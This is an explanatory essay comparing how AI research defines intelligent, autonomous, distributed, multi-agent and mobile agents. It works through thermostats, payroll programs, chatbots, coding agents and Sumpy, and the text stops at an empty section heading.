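# What counts as an agent in AI: intelligent, autonomous, distributed, multi-agent and mobile agents compared

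## What does AI research mean by an agent, and what are the five labels?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, called its environment, and acts on them. The environment may be physical, like the floor under a cleaning robot, or digital, like the files on a computer. By this definition, people, animals, robots and at least some programs are agents, though researchers have never agreed on which programs.

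Researchers have also sorted agents into kinds, and five labels are common. Roughly, "intelligent" concerns whether an agent reasons or learns, "autonomous" how much it operates on its own, "distributed" whether it is spread over several computers, "multi-agent" whether it needs other agents, and "mobile" whether it can move from one machine to another.

Part of the difficulty in defining an agent comes from ordinary English. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) reviewed about ten definitions then in use and found two common meanings behind them. An agent can be one who acts, or one who acts in place of another with permission. The second meaning presupposes the first, since whoever acts for another also acts. Franklin and Graesser based their own definition on the first alone: a system that senses and acts on its environment over time, in pursuit of its own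 agenda. A bacterium fits only the first meaning, because it acts for nobody. A program that trades shares for its owner can fit both, but whether it had permission for a particular trade depends on the owner's instructions as well as on the program. *Software agents* (Nwana, 1996) saw no chance of a consensus definition, partly because people already used the word for travel agents and estate agents.

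### Three definitions, from broad to narrow

Russell and Norvig use the first meaning very broadly in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person's sensors include eyes and ears, and their actuators include hands and a voice. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending packets.

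A percept is what the agent takes in at one instant, and a percept sequence is everything it has taken in so far. If P* is the set of all possible percept sequences and A is the set of available actions, the agent's behaviour is a function f: P* → A, which Russell and Norvig call the agent function. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, with the function "if the current square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square". Two agents can have the same agent function even if they compute it with very different programs.

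Almost anything qualifies as an agent under this definition. Even a pocket calculator could be described as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it receives the percept "2 + 2 =". Russell and Norvig accept this. They treat the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and don't expect it to divide the world into agents and non-agents. The only problem with describing a calculator this way is that it doesn't help anyone understand calculators. This definition is the broadest in use, so it makes sense to keep the plain word "agent" for it and name the narrower senses where they matter.

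A narrower pair of definitions comes from a survey of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*. They begin with a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt, that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses researchers in AI. Wooldridge and Jennings did not think the disagreement need do much harm while people were building useful systems, but they worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term. So they separated a weak notion from a stronger one. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

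- autonomy: it operates without the direct intervention of humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, in addition to responding to events.

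Even the weak notion is much stricter than the textbook one. It rules out a calculator, for instance, which never takes the initiative. Wooldridge and Jennings picture an agent in the weak sense as a process on a Unix computer, a program that keeps running alongside others and exchanges messages with them.

The stronger notion adds that people either think about the system or build it in terms more usually applied to human beings, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A system can meet this condition because a programmer stored an explicit list of beliefs and intentions in the software, or because observers find it convenient to talk about its beliefs, which depends partly on the observers. Wooldridge and Jennings take up an example from the AI researcher Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current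 whenever it believes we want it to. Shoham said this description adds nothing to our understanding because we already know how the switch works. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires attributing mental attitudes to it, including at least one that carries information (belief or knowledge) and at least one that guides action (such as desire or intention). Awkwardly, a system could stop being an agent in this sense once engineers understood it well enough to describe it more simply.

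### Where the five labels came from

Nwana traces the software agent to Hewitt's actor model and dates it to 1977, but the idea is a few years older. Hewitt (1973), in *A Universal Modular Actor Formalism for Artificial Intelligence*, described an actor as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". *Concurrent Object Oriented Programming*, a later article on actor languages, says Hewitt introduced the term "actor" to describe reasoning agents. An actor is a self-contained piece of program with its own internal state. It runs at the same time as other actors and interacts with them only through messages. When it receives a message, it can send messages, create new actors, and set how it will handle the next message. The 1977 paper, *Viewing Control Structures as Patterns of Passing Messages*, applied this model to intelligence as a whole. It proposed modelling intelligence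 as a society of communicating experts, each of which can be divided into a smaller society.

The word "distributed" had a more practical origin. In a history of their laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Lesser and Corkill recall that in 1976 Robert Kahn of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, suggested linking inexpensive microprocessors by packet radio, an early form of wireless networking, to interpret sensor readings together. The processors would be in different places, and the radio links could carry little data between them. Lesser had worked on a speech-understanding program called Hearsay-II, and he wondered whether its methods for resolving errors would also handle the uncertainty caused by such limited communication. He and a colleague tested the idea on a simulated sensor network and reported the work in 1979. Researchers called the field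 distributed AI and later multi-agent systems.

The term "multi-agent system" once had a narrower meaning. According to Durfee and Rosenschein's *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, it first referred to a new branch of distributed AI. The established branch, distributed problem solving, started from a problem and looked for ways to make several programs solve it together. Its researchers assumed that the programs would share tasks and report truthfully, since their designers had built them to. Researchers in the newer branch borrowed from economics and game theory the assumption that each agent pursues its own benefit, and studied the conditions under which such agents would still cooperate. By the mid-1990s the distinction had mostly disappeared, and people were using "multi-agent system" for any collection of interacting agents, where an "agent" might be a human being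 or a single rule in a program.

Around 1994, the word "agent" became fashionable outside the laboratories. Nwana and Ndumu, in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, connect its sudden popularity in the computing press with the growth of the World Wide Web. In July 1994, Communications of the ACM ran an issue on intelligent agents. In an article for that issue, quoted in Elon University's record of predictions, Pattie Maes of MIT imagined programs that would serve as a "personal assistant" and become competent by learning from the user. Forecasts put the market at billions of dollars by 2000. Nwana thought they were perhaps too optimistic, and wrote that truly smart agents did not yet exist.

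Mobile agents date from the same decade, but the idea came from computer networking. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) presents General Magic's Telescript, a language for programs that move between computers while they run, as the first commercial version of the idea. White chose the word "agent", in the second everyday meaning of acting for another, to stress that the program still represents the computer that sent it while it runs on somebody else's.

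The five labels have separate histories, but encyclopedias usually list them side by side as concepts related to the software agent, without citing a source for the list.

| Label | Usual encyclopedia definition | Research behind the label |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Shows some aspects of artificial intelligence, such as reasoning | Mainstream AI, which took up agents in earnest from the mid to late 1980s |
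| Autonomous agent | Can modify its methods of achieving its objectives | Work on robots and software in changing, uncertain environments |
| Distributed agent | Runs on physically distinct computers | Distributed AI, from the late 1970s |
| Multi-agent system | Distributed agents that work together on an objective no single agent could accomplish alone | The branch of distributed AI that drew on economics and game theory |
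| Mobile agent | Can relocate its execution onto different processors | Computer networking in the 1990s |

The entry for autonomy doesn't seem to match the weak notion. Wooldridge and Jennings meant freedom from direct intervention, but the entry is about changing one's methods, and a program could plausibly have either without the other.

### How a language-model agent works

Nwana and Ndumu illustrated the promise of agents in the 1990s with a traveller going from a town outside London to a city on the East Coast of the United States. The traveller's own software agent would find the airlines, railways and hotels, negotiate with the software representing each, and return an itinerary. About five years into the fashion for agents, they judged that much of the groundwork was missing. Programs from different makers had no shared definitions of terms as simple as "journey leg", a problem they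 thought was badly neglected.

Current agents approach such tasks differently, using a language model, which can work from a timetable written for people. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, called the scaffold, which gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Suppose a user asks for a repair to a program that fails one of its tests. The scaffold sends the model this request along with descriptions of the available tools, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. The model produces a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The first call might run the tests. The scaffold carries out the call and adds the result, an error message, to the record of the task. It then sends the longer record back to the model, whose next call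 might open the file named in the error message. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent in this narrow sense, in which the language model decides during the task which actions to take, in what order and how many. The paper calls the resulting series of steps an execution path. A step may be a call to the model, the use of a tool, or the delegation of work to another agent. The same agent may take different paths on two attempts at the same task, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths range from a handful of steps to thousands. Information the agent retrieves early on becomes part of what the model uses to choose later steps.

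The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, normally stay fixed throughout, while the record grows. Developers can run many copies of one model at once, each with its own record. Each running copy is called an instance.

Wooldridge and Jennings describe the "softbot" of the early 1990s, a program whose actuators were Unix commands for moving or compressing files and whose sensors were commands for listing them. A language-model agent at a command line has much the same sensors and actuators. The main difference is that a language model now selects the next command. By the textbook definition, the agent is the model and scaffold together, because without a scaffold the model can affect its environment only by outputting text.

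### Six systems to test the labels on

Definitions of agency are easier to judge against fixed cases. The first two are common in the literature, and Franklin and Graesser use both. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. It has one sense, one kind of action and almost no memory, and it runs continuously for years. A payroll program starts once a month, reads employees' hours and pay rates, calculates what each is owed, issues the payments and stops. It does far more calculation than the thermostat, and its mistakes matter more. Franklin and Graesser also consider a version that starts itself on a certain day of the month.

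The next two systems use a language model. One is a chatbot that answers a single question and keeps nothing afterwards. It has no tools and gets no second turn. The other is a coding agent that works through the cycle described above, with permission to read and edit the files of one software project and to run commands there. Both could run on the same weights, so if only one of them is an agent in some sense, the difference has to lie in the scaffold and in what it connects the model to.

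The fifth system is a fleet of coding agents. A user gives it a job too big for one record, such as translating a large program into another programming language. An orchestrator, which may be a language-model agent or a plain program, divides the job, assigns each part to a separate instance, and combines the results. The instances may run on different computers and may exchange messages with one another.

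The last label, mobile agent, refers to a program that moves itself from server to server, as in Telescript. White describes an instruction called "go", which takes a "ticket" stating the destination and the terms of the trip, such as a deadline. When the program reaches that instruction, the computer sends the program's procedure and current state together across the network. If the trip succeeds, the next instruction runs at the destination. If it fails, the program stays where it was and handles the failure as its author specified. In White's example, the program goes to a ticket seller's computer to obtain theatre seats and then returns home to report. Downloading a program before running it was already routine in 1996, but a mobile agent moves while it is running, so one that has compared prices at two shops still has those prices when it reaches a third.

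## What separates an agent from an ordinary program?

The textbook definition can't separate agents from programs because, as Franklin and Graesser argued in 1996, every program meets it. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, then receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. On this reading, the payroll program senses employees' hours and acts by issuing payments, and a compiler senses a programmer's code and acts by producing machine instructions. They concluded that a useful contrast between agents and programs needs a narrower notion of environment, sensing or acting.

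The problem extends beyond software. Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include a lamp as well as a dog, a worm and a corporation. Requiring autonomy and rationality may not solve this. Wooldridge and Jennings pointed out in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* that a transistor, a simple electronic switch, would still qualify, because it operates without anyone's intervention and can be consistently described as maximising its performance by some measure.

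Franklin and Graesser tested the payroll program against other definitions of the time. Pattie Maes required an agent to pursue goals in a complex, dynamic environment, and Franklin and Graesser weren't sure this ruled payroll out. IBM required some degree of independence, which a payroll program might have if it started itself on a certain day of the month. Wooldridge and Jennings required communication, but a payroll program could have a graphical interface and a primitive communication language. Jose Brustoloni's definition excluded payroll by requiring purposeful action in the real world, but it also excluded all other software.

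### Franklin and Graesser's definition, clause by clause

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system within and part of an environment that senses that environment and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it will sense in the future. Although the definition says "autonomous", they meant it to capture what all agents have in common. They expected it to "fail around the edges" because they thought only mathematical concepts have sharp edges.

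Because an agent must be situated in an environment, nobody can tell whether a system is an agent by inspecting the system alone. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot with only visual sensors, which may be an agent in a lit room but isn't one in the dark. The environment can also be very simple. *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (Franklin, 1997) describes a thermostat's environment with a single variable, the temperature.

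The textbook definition also depends on the environment, since a system needs only some environment in which we can view it as sensing and acting. We can always find one, such as a payroll program's input file and the bank that receives its payments. Franklin and Graesser kept this dependence but relied on the other clauses of their definition to exclude most ordinary programs, however broadly someone defines the environment.

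They also read "senses" and "acts" more strictly than the textbook does, requiring that nothing else has to feed an agent its input or interpret and use its output. Franklin later added that an action changes the state of an environment, but that many such changes aren't actions. A planet moves without acting, and when a hammer drives in a nail, the carpenter acts and the hammer is an instrument. Franklin classed payroll programs as instruments too, because the user acts through them, but he said that a thermostat does act. The comparison with the hammer doesn't explain this difference by itself, because one could equally say that a householder heats the house and uses the thermostat to do it.

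Franklin and Graesser's phrase "over time" means that an agent must run continuously, though they don't give a minimum duration. A payroll program runs once and then, as they put it, "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. A software agent typically runs until it shuts itself down, and a creature in an artificial-life simulation often runs until something eats it.

The requirement that an agent have an agenda is easy to meet, because Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer built in as well as drives that evolved. According to Franklin, a thermostat has exactly one drive, to keep the temperature within a range, and stating that drive just describes a causal mechanism inside the device. By this standard a payroll program also has an agenda, to pay people what they are owed, and Franklin and Graesser don't use the agenda clause to exclude it. The clause probably does more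 to exclude natural processes. A river wears away its banks and the altered banks redirect the river, but it is hard to name a purpose the river has.

The clause about future sensing is mainly what separates an agent from an ordinary program. A thermostat switches on the heating and then senses the warmer air, whereas a payroll program's payments normally don't change the file of hours it reads the next month. Franklin adds that an agent has to fit its environment, which means it must sense the parts that matter to its needs and be able to act in ways that meet them. A thermostat connected to the radiators of a house across the street could go on sensing and switching, but it would no longer qualify as an agent because it couldn't heat the room it senses.

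The word "normally" allows for exceptions. For example, an underpaid employee may complain, and the accounts department may then correct the hours that the program reads next month. This is a kind of feedback, and Franklin and Graesser don't say how direct the effect has to be. Their verdict on payroll still seems reasonable, because nothing in the program responds to the effects of its earlier payments. If the program started itself every month, it would arguably gain continuity, but it wouldn't get any more feedback.

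### Spell checkers and thermostats

Two spell checkers could use the same dictionary and rules, yet only one might count as an agent. The first checks a finished letter when the writer asks, reports the errors and stops. Franklin and Graesser say that such a program is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as a payroll program. The second watches the writer type and corrects mistakes on the fly, and they say it "might well be" an agent. Unlike the first, it keeps running while the writer types, and its corrections change the text it reads next.

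The thermostat meets every clause of Franklin and Graesser's definition, and they accept this. They place it at the low end of a range that has human beings at the top, and they call its control structure "absurdly simple". They don't require a minimum level of complexity, which would exclude it, because they want to define the broadest class first and then pick out narrower ones by adding properties such as learning or mobility. They concede that the broadest class, which also includes bacteria and computer viruses, is no doubt too large to be useful.

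Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) made the opposite choice in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*. They agree that a thermostat is autonomous and situated in an environment, as is xbiff, a small Unix program that displays an icon when a user receives email. But they deny that either is an agent because neither is flexible, by which they mean responsive, able to take the initiative, and social. Wooldridge, writing alone in a textbook chapter on intelligent agents, calls both of them agents, but not intelligent ones. The two texts differ only on whether flexibility is part of the definition of an agent or of an intelligent agent.

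Franklin and Graesser's definition is harder to apply to xbiff, because the program's icon affects the mailbox it monitors only if a person notices the icon and decides to read the mail.

### Objects and expert systems

Another way to separate agents from ordinary programs is by who decides whether an action happens. In object-oriented programming, software consists of objects, which hold data and offer operations, called methods, that other objects can invoke. A bank-account object might hold a balance and offer a method for withdrawing money. If the programmer makes the balance private, no other part of the program can alter it directly, so the object controls its own state. But Wooldridge observes that it doesn't control its own behaviour, because any other object can invoke a public method at any time, and the method runs. An agent instead receives a request, which it may decline.

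Objects that always carry out requests cause no trouble when one team designs the whole system, because the team can assume that they share a goal. Wooldridge was thinking of systems in which different organisations build the agents, so one agent may request an action that is against the interests of the agent asked to perform it.

One objection is that a programmer can write a decision into a method, so that the account refuses a withdrawal when the balance is too low. Wooldridge grants this but replies that such refusals aren't part of the basic object-oriented model. His contrast therefore works better for ways of designing software than for individual programs. He makes a similar concession about running independently. Each agent has its own thread of control, so it can run alongside the others without waiting for a call, but programmers also build "active objects" that do this. Wooldridge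 regards these as essentially agents that may lack flexibility. He also counts the thermostat as an agent, which is a little odd because it obeys anyone who turns its dial.

Expert systems were programs that solved problems or gave advice in a specialised field, and Wooldridge calls them the most important AI technology of the 1980s. The classic example is MYCIN, which was designed to help physicians treat blood infections. A user supplied facts about the patient, and MYCIN derived a conclusion from them. It did far more reasoning than a thermostat does, but Wooldridge contrasts it with agents because it was "disembodied". It had no sensors, so it relied on a person for information, and it left any action on the patient to a person too. Jennings and colleagues draw the same contrast, but it doesn't apply to every expert system. Some of those that control equipment in real time look very much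 like agents, and Wooldridge mentions one called ARCHON.

Russell and Norvig seem to disagree with Wooldridge. The 1995 edition of their textbook lists a medical diagnosis system among its examples of agents. Its percepts are symptoms, findings and the patient's answers, its actions are questions, tests and treatments, and its environment is the patient and the hospital. Such a system could be much like MYCIN. The difference is that Wooldridge treats the person at the keyboard as a middleman, while Russell and Norvig leave that person out of their description.

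Russell and Norvig's version has some merit. When a program asks a question, it affects the input it receives next, which is the kind of feedback Franklin and Graesser wanted. But they also wanted an agent to work without a person supplying its input or using its output, and a consultation program needs a person for both. MYCIN therefore probably falls outside their definition, and Franklin explicitly treats an expert system as an instrument of its user.

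### The chatbot and the coding agent

The single-question chatbot resembles the spell checker that runs on request, because it stops after one answer and never senses what that answer does in the world. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *A practical guide to building AI agents*, which excludes applications that don't use the language model to control how the work proceeds, such as simple chatbots and single-turn language models. OpenAI's developer page *Building agents* also excludes systems that only answer questions.

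The best argument for counting a chatbot as an agent is that its output affects its later input. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced. This happens perhaps hundreds of times in one answer, so an early mistake can lead to others later.

Whether this counts as feedback depends on where the chatbot ends and its environment begins. Franklin leaves some room for it by allowing internal actions, such as producing a plan, and noting that some people might consider recalling an image from memory to be internal sensing. But his definition with Graesser requires an agent to sense and act on its environment, and the half-written answer looks more like the chatbot's memory. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) sets a minimum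 condition that one can distinguish an agent from its environment, which is difficult if the chatbot's environment consists of its own unfinished sentences.

A chatbot in a longer conversation is harder to classify, because the user's second message depends on the chatbot's first answer. Franklin and Graesser counted Julia, a program that talked to people in a text-based online world, as a software agent. But Julia also moved around that world on its own, while a chatbot waits for the next message.

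The coding agent gets much better feedback. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the company's coding agent, Codex, can use its tools to edit code on the user's machine. If it then reruns a failing test, the result depends on the edit, so the feedback is about as direct as a thermostat's. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by this kind of closed loop, and uses it to distinguish agents from single-shot model calls and from fixed automation scripts that don't change their behaviour when observations change.

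A sceptic could still argue that agents are continuous with ordinary programs. Every turn of Codex ends with a message that returns control to the user, and the agent then does nothing until the next message arrives, much like the payroll program between months. The sceptic could also argue that the user repairs the program, since the task was the user's idea, and that the coding agent is the instrument, like the carpenter's hammer.

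Neither argument seems decisive. Franklin and Graesser expected a software agent to run until it decides to stop, and in Codex, OpenAI lets the model end the cycle. Franklin and Graesser also accepted agendas set by someone else. Unlike a carpenter, who directs every blow of the hammer, the user of a coding agent may not know which file it will open next.

The sceptic has a stronger case with easy requests. When the model answers one without calling any tool, it does only what the chatbot does. Similarly, a coding agent whose user has withdrawn all its permissions is like the robot in the dark. Its weights are the same, but it no longer has the environment in which it was an agent.

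### A tool for analysis or a dividing line

Russell and Norvig would probably think that much of this argument misses the point. If the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, the question is whether describing a thermostat or a chatbot as an agent helps anyone. The 1995 edition uses a clock as an example. A clock can be seen as an inanimate object, or as a simple agent that keeps moving its hands in the proper way whatever happens around it. If its owner takes it from California to Australia, it will show the wrong time, but Russell and Norvig say it is still acting rationally because it cannot perceive the journey.

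The description separates acting badly from lacking information, a distinction that is useful for more complicated machines. In a later edition, Russell and Norvig add that all of engineering can be seen as designing artefacts that interact with the world. AI is at one end of this spectrum, where the artefacts have significant computing resources and face nontrivial decisions. The spectrum has no natural dividing line between agents and programs.

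Franklin and Graesser were closer to this view than their definition suggests. They quoted Russell and Norvig's remark with approval and agreed that real-world categories are fuzzy. They still wanted a definition because they hoped it would give researchers a set of names they could use without much ambiguity. Both pairs accept that some cases will be unclear, but they disagree about whether it is worth having a definition that gives a firm answer about the payroll program.

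Language models have made the lack of such an answer more noticeable. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) connects the growing confusion with the many language-model applications now called "AI agents". It also criticises definitions that concentrate on language models, because they overlook the rest of agent research. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) found product descriptions so vague that they left open whether a simple prompt-and-response system would count. Most of the descriptions in that review did at least imply that an agent can take one step without user input. Even a payroll program meets this condition, since it calculates and pays a whole company's wages without user input, and Franklin and Graesser worked to exclude that program.

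Russell and Norvig's approach suits an engineer who already knows what a system does and wants a convenient way to describe it. It is less helpful to someone who has only the word "agent" on a product page. That person would learn more from knowing whether the product senses the effects of its own actions and how long it runs without a new request.

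## How do the five labels relate to one another?

The five labels describe different properties, so several can apply to the same system. "Intelligent", "autonomous" and "mobile" each describe a single agent, and an agent can be both intelligent and mobile. "Multi-agent" describes a group of agents. "Distributed" depends on the hardware, because the same program may run on one computer or on several.

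In the 1990s, researchers proposed several schemes for arranging such properties. Of three from 1996, one uses a checklist, another uses overlapping circles, and the third uses a graph with three axes.

### A checklist of nine properties

Franklin and Graesser divide their broad class of agents with nine properties, which they collected from other people's definitions.

| Property | Meaning | Does every agent have it? |
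|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds in good time to changes in its environment | Yes |
| Autonomous | Exercises control over its own actions | Yes |
| Goal-oriented | Does more than simply respond to its environment | Yes |
| Temporally continuous | Runs continuously | Yes |
| Communicative | Communicates with other agents, perhaps including people | Optional |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour because of previous experience | Optional |
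| Mobile | Moves itself from one machine to another | Optional |
| Flexible | Takes actions that don't follow a script | Optional |
| Character | Has a believable personality and emotional state | Optional |

Franklin and Graesser warn that having the four properties shared by every agent is not enough to meet their definition. They don't say what else is needed, but one missing requirement is that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat connected to a neighbour's radiators has all four properties to the same degree as a normal thermostat, but it never senses the heat it produces.

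The thermostat is also a problem for the table. Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent, so it should be goal-oriented, but it seems only to respond to the temperature. They could reply that keeping a room warm is a purpose, and "purposeful" is another of their names for this property. In that case, the table's definition of "goal-oriented" is stricter than they need.

The other five properties are optional, and an agent can have any combination of them. If each is a yes-or-no matter, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Mobile, learning agents, for example, are a subclass of both mobile agents and learning agents.

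Some of the 32 combinations may have no members. For example, an agent probably could not learn from experience if all its actions followed a script, unless the script also covered the learning.

Franklin and Graesser also tried a tree, like the one biologists use for species. They divided agents into biological, robotic and computational ones, and computational agents into software agents and artificial-life agents. They split software agents into task-specific agents, entertainment agents and computer viruses. They then considered further two-way splits, such as learning or non-learning and mobile or non-mobile, but realised that this amounted to classifying agents by subsets of a list of features, which the table already does. A tree would also have to put some splits above others, and nothing about agents makes mobility more basic than learning.

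The checklist usefully turns competing definitions into compatible descriptions. Barbara Hayes-Roth required an agent to reason, so Franklin and Graesser call hers a reasoning agent. Wooldridge and Jennings required communication, so theirs is a communicative agent, and a program can be both. By contrast, Jose Brustoloni sorted agents into regulation agents, which neither plan nor learn; planning agents; and adaptive agents, which both plan and learn. His scheme has no category for an agent that learns without planning.

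Of the five labels, only autonomy, which is required, and mobility, which is optional, have their own rows in the checklist. Intelligence has no row, though learning and flexibility come close. Distribution has no row either. "Communicative" is closest to "multi-agent", but it describes what one agent can do, and that agent may have no other agent to communicate with.

### Overlapping circles and a list of seven types

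Nwana thought agents should ideally have three attributes: autonomy, learning and cooperation. He drew these as overlapping areas and counted only things in an overlap as agents.

An agent that combines autonomy and cooperation is a collaborative agent. One of Nwana's examples is a Carnegie Mellon University system that planned campus visits. Its agents looked up a visitor's interests, then queried the calendar agents of suitable staff to find out which staff were willing to meet her and when. Autonomy and learning make an interface agent, such as a scheduling program that learns that its user dislikes meetings on Friday afternoons. Cooperation and learning without autonomy make a collaborative learning agent. An agent with all three attributes is a smart agent.

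Nwana's rule that an agent needs at least two of three yes-or-no attributes (autonomy, cooperation and learning) allows four of the eight possible combinations. The rule excludes most expert systems, which he considered largely autonomous but typically unable to cooperate or learn, and it seems to exclude the thermostat for the same reason. Nwana added that the overlaps show where the emphasis lies, so a collaborative agent may still learn a little.

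Nwana's circles also allow an agent without autonomy, which Franklin and Graesser's checklist rules out. The disagreement had little practical effect, because Nwana knew of no collaborative learning agents, meaning programs that cooperate and learn without being autonomous, and he dropped that category from his final list.

Nwana also classified agents as static or mobile, and as deliberative or reactive. A deliberative agent plans using an internal model of the world, while a reactive agent responds directly to the current state of its environment. These two distinctions and the four types from the circles already give sixteen categories, such as the mobile reactive collaborative agent. Nwana admitted that such names were "quite a mouthful". He also considered an agent's role, such as gathering information from the web, and whether it was a hybrid of two or more approaches.

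He described the result as a "truly multi-dimensional space" and, for the sake of clarity, collapsed it into one list of seven types:

- collaborative agents
- interface agents
- mobile agents
- information or Internet agents
- reactive agents
- hybrid agents
- smart agents

Two reviewers of the article objected to this list. One argued that Nwana had mixed agents defined by what they do with agents defined by their underlying technology. The reviewer put information, interface and collaborative agents in the first group and mobile, reactive and hybrid agents in the second, and would have preferred a two-dimensional classification. Each agent would then be classified on both dimensions, so the same agent could be both a mobile agent and an information agent.

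Nwana mostly disagreed. He replied that only information agents are defined by what they do, while collaborative and interface agents are defined by what they are. He also denied that "reactive" was merely a technology for building other kinds of agent, because the researchers behind reactive agents had their own hypothesis that intelligent behaviour could arise without an internal model of the world. He did accept that an agent need not be mobile. He said that an earlier, more hierarchical version of his typology had been less clear, that he had "deliberately traded in accuracy for clarity", and that other people's typologies were just as contentious.

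Nwana's point about reactive agents is fair, but it doesn't answer the main complaint, which is that his types overlap when readers will probably assume that types in a single list exclude one another. He says that information agents may be static or mobile. He also interprets the title of a 1994 paper, "Collaborative interface agents", as meaning static collaborative interface agents, which belong to two of his seven types. The list works better as a record of how people were using the word "agent" in 1996, which was part of his purpose.

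In their later reappraisal, Nwana and Ndumu divided the field into two parts, multi-agent systems and autonomous interface or information agents, and put mobile agents in the second. They took this division from two of the field's conferences. It separates mobile agents from multi-agent systems, even though Nwana had written that mobile agents cooperate.

### IBM's three axes

The checklist and the circles mostly show whether an agent has a property. IBM's *Intelligent Agent Resource Manager*, a 1996 technical paper, uses three axes to show how much of a property an agent has.

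The intelligence axis measures how much an agent reasons and learns. A simple agent runs a script when an event occurs. A more capable one applies a set of rules, and a sophisticated one learns about its user's aims and the resources available to it.

The agency axis measures autonomy and authority. An agent at the bottom only runs asynchronously, while other work continues. Higher up, an agent represents its user and interacts with data, applications and services. At the top, it collaborates and negotiates with other agents, for instance in an electronic auction.

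Static agents are lowest on the mobility axis. Next are scripts written on one machine and sent to another before they run, so they carry no work in progress. Agents that move while running, such as Telescript programs, are highest.

IBM illustrates its design with an agent attached to a program for reading Internet news. Every half-hour, a timer triggers a rule and the agent tells the news reader to refresh. When an article on Java security arrives, the agent follows another rule and saves it in a collection made for the user. This agent would rank modestly on the intelligence axis because it applies rules without learning, somewhere in the middle of the agency axis because it interacts with an application, and at the bottom of the mobility axis. IBM said that the agents commonly in use at the time were mainly static, with some reasoning.

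IBM also set a minimum level of capability for an intelligent agent, which static agents could meet. Nwana agreed that mobility was not required, calling it neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent. He complained that the popular computing press had made the public think of agents and mobile agents as almost the same thing.

The agency axis is the weakest part of IBM's scheme because it measures at least two things, contact with other agents and freedom from supervision. One program might run unattended for months without meeting another agent, while another might negotiate all day but ask its owner to approve every offer. The second program ranks higher on contact and lower on freedom from supervision, so its place on the axis is unclear. Nwana's circles handle this case better because they separate autonomy from cooperation.

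IBM didn't give distribution an axis, but it noted that a static agent can be distributed. In its design, the parts that sense and act can be on the user's computer while the part that applies the rules is on a server. The news agent would then run on two computers without moving or becoming two agents. Nwana pointed out that the modules of an ordinary distributed program don't count as agents, partly because they aren't autonomous in his sense.

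### Sumpy, or several agents on one machine

A small program called Sumpy suggests that a multi-agent system can run on a single machine. The usual encyclopedia definition, which says that multi-agent systems consist of distributed agents, would require at least two.

*Control Structures for Software Agents* (Song, 1997) describes Sumpy, an agent that helps maintain a Unix file system by compressing files to save disk space and backing them up. Its subsumption architecture consists of layers that each handle one task. A programmer can add a layer for a new task without changing the existing ones.

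Sumpy looks after a single file system on one machine, but Franklin and Graesser conclude that it is a multi-agent system as well as an agent. Its four subagents are Wanderer, which moves around the file system; Compressor, which compresses files; Back-Up, which copies them; and Sleepy, which puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each can issue its own Unix commands to sense (by listing the files in a directory, for example) and to act (by moving to another directory). Each also has a simple agenda, runs continuously, and affects what it will sense next, so all four meet the definition of an agent.

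They don't think every layered program divides this way. In some designs, only the bottom layer senses and only the top layer acts, so no layer does both and none is likely to be an agent.

There are reasons to doubt that Sumpy is a multi-agent system. Its subagents hardly communicate, although each has access to what the others sense. Franklin and Graesser suggest calling a multi-agent system "discrete" if its agents don't communicate at all and "fully connected" if each communicates with every other. Sumpy is close to discrete. A subagent can also suppress the layers below it, which raises the question of whether Wanderer is autonomous if Compressor can stop it. Franklin and Graesser compare Wanderer to a person in jail or in a lift, who has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous.

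Song's dissertation raises a more serious doubt because it also describes a separate "multiple agent version", MultiSUMPY, designed to show agents collaborating and avoiding collisions. This suggests that Song counted the original Sumpy as one agent. If so, Sumpy isn't a counterexample to the encyclopedia definition.

But the argument doesn't depend on Sumpy. One computer can run many of the Unix processes that Wooldridge and Jennings had in mind as agents, and a large enough computer could run many coding agents. Moving half of the coding agents to a second computer might speed up the work, but it wouldn't change the number of agents.

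A system can therefore be distributed, multi-agent, both or neither. IBM's news agent can be one agent on two computers, while Sumpy, if Franklin and Graesser are right, is several agents on one computer. A fleet of coding agents may be several agents on several computers, and a thermostat is one agent on one device.

### The six test systems under the five labels

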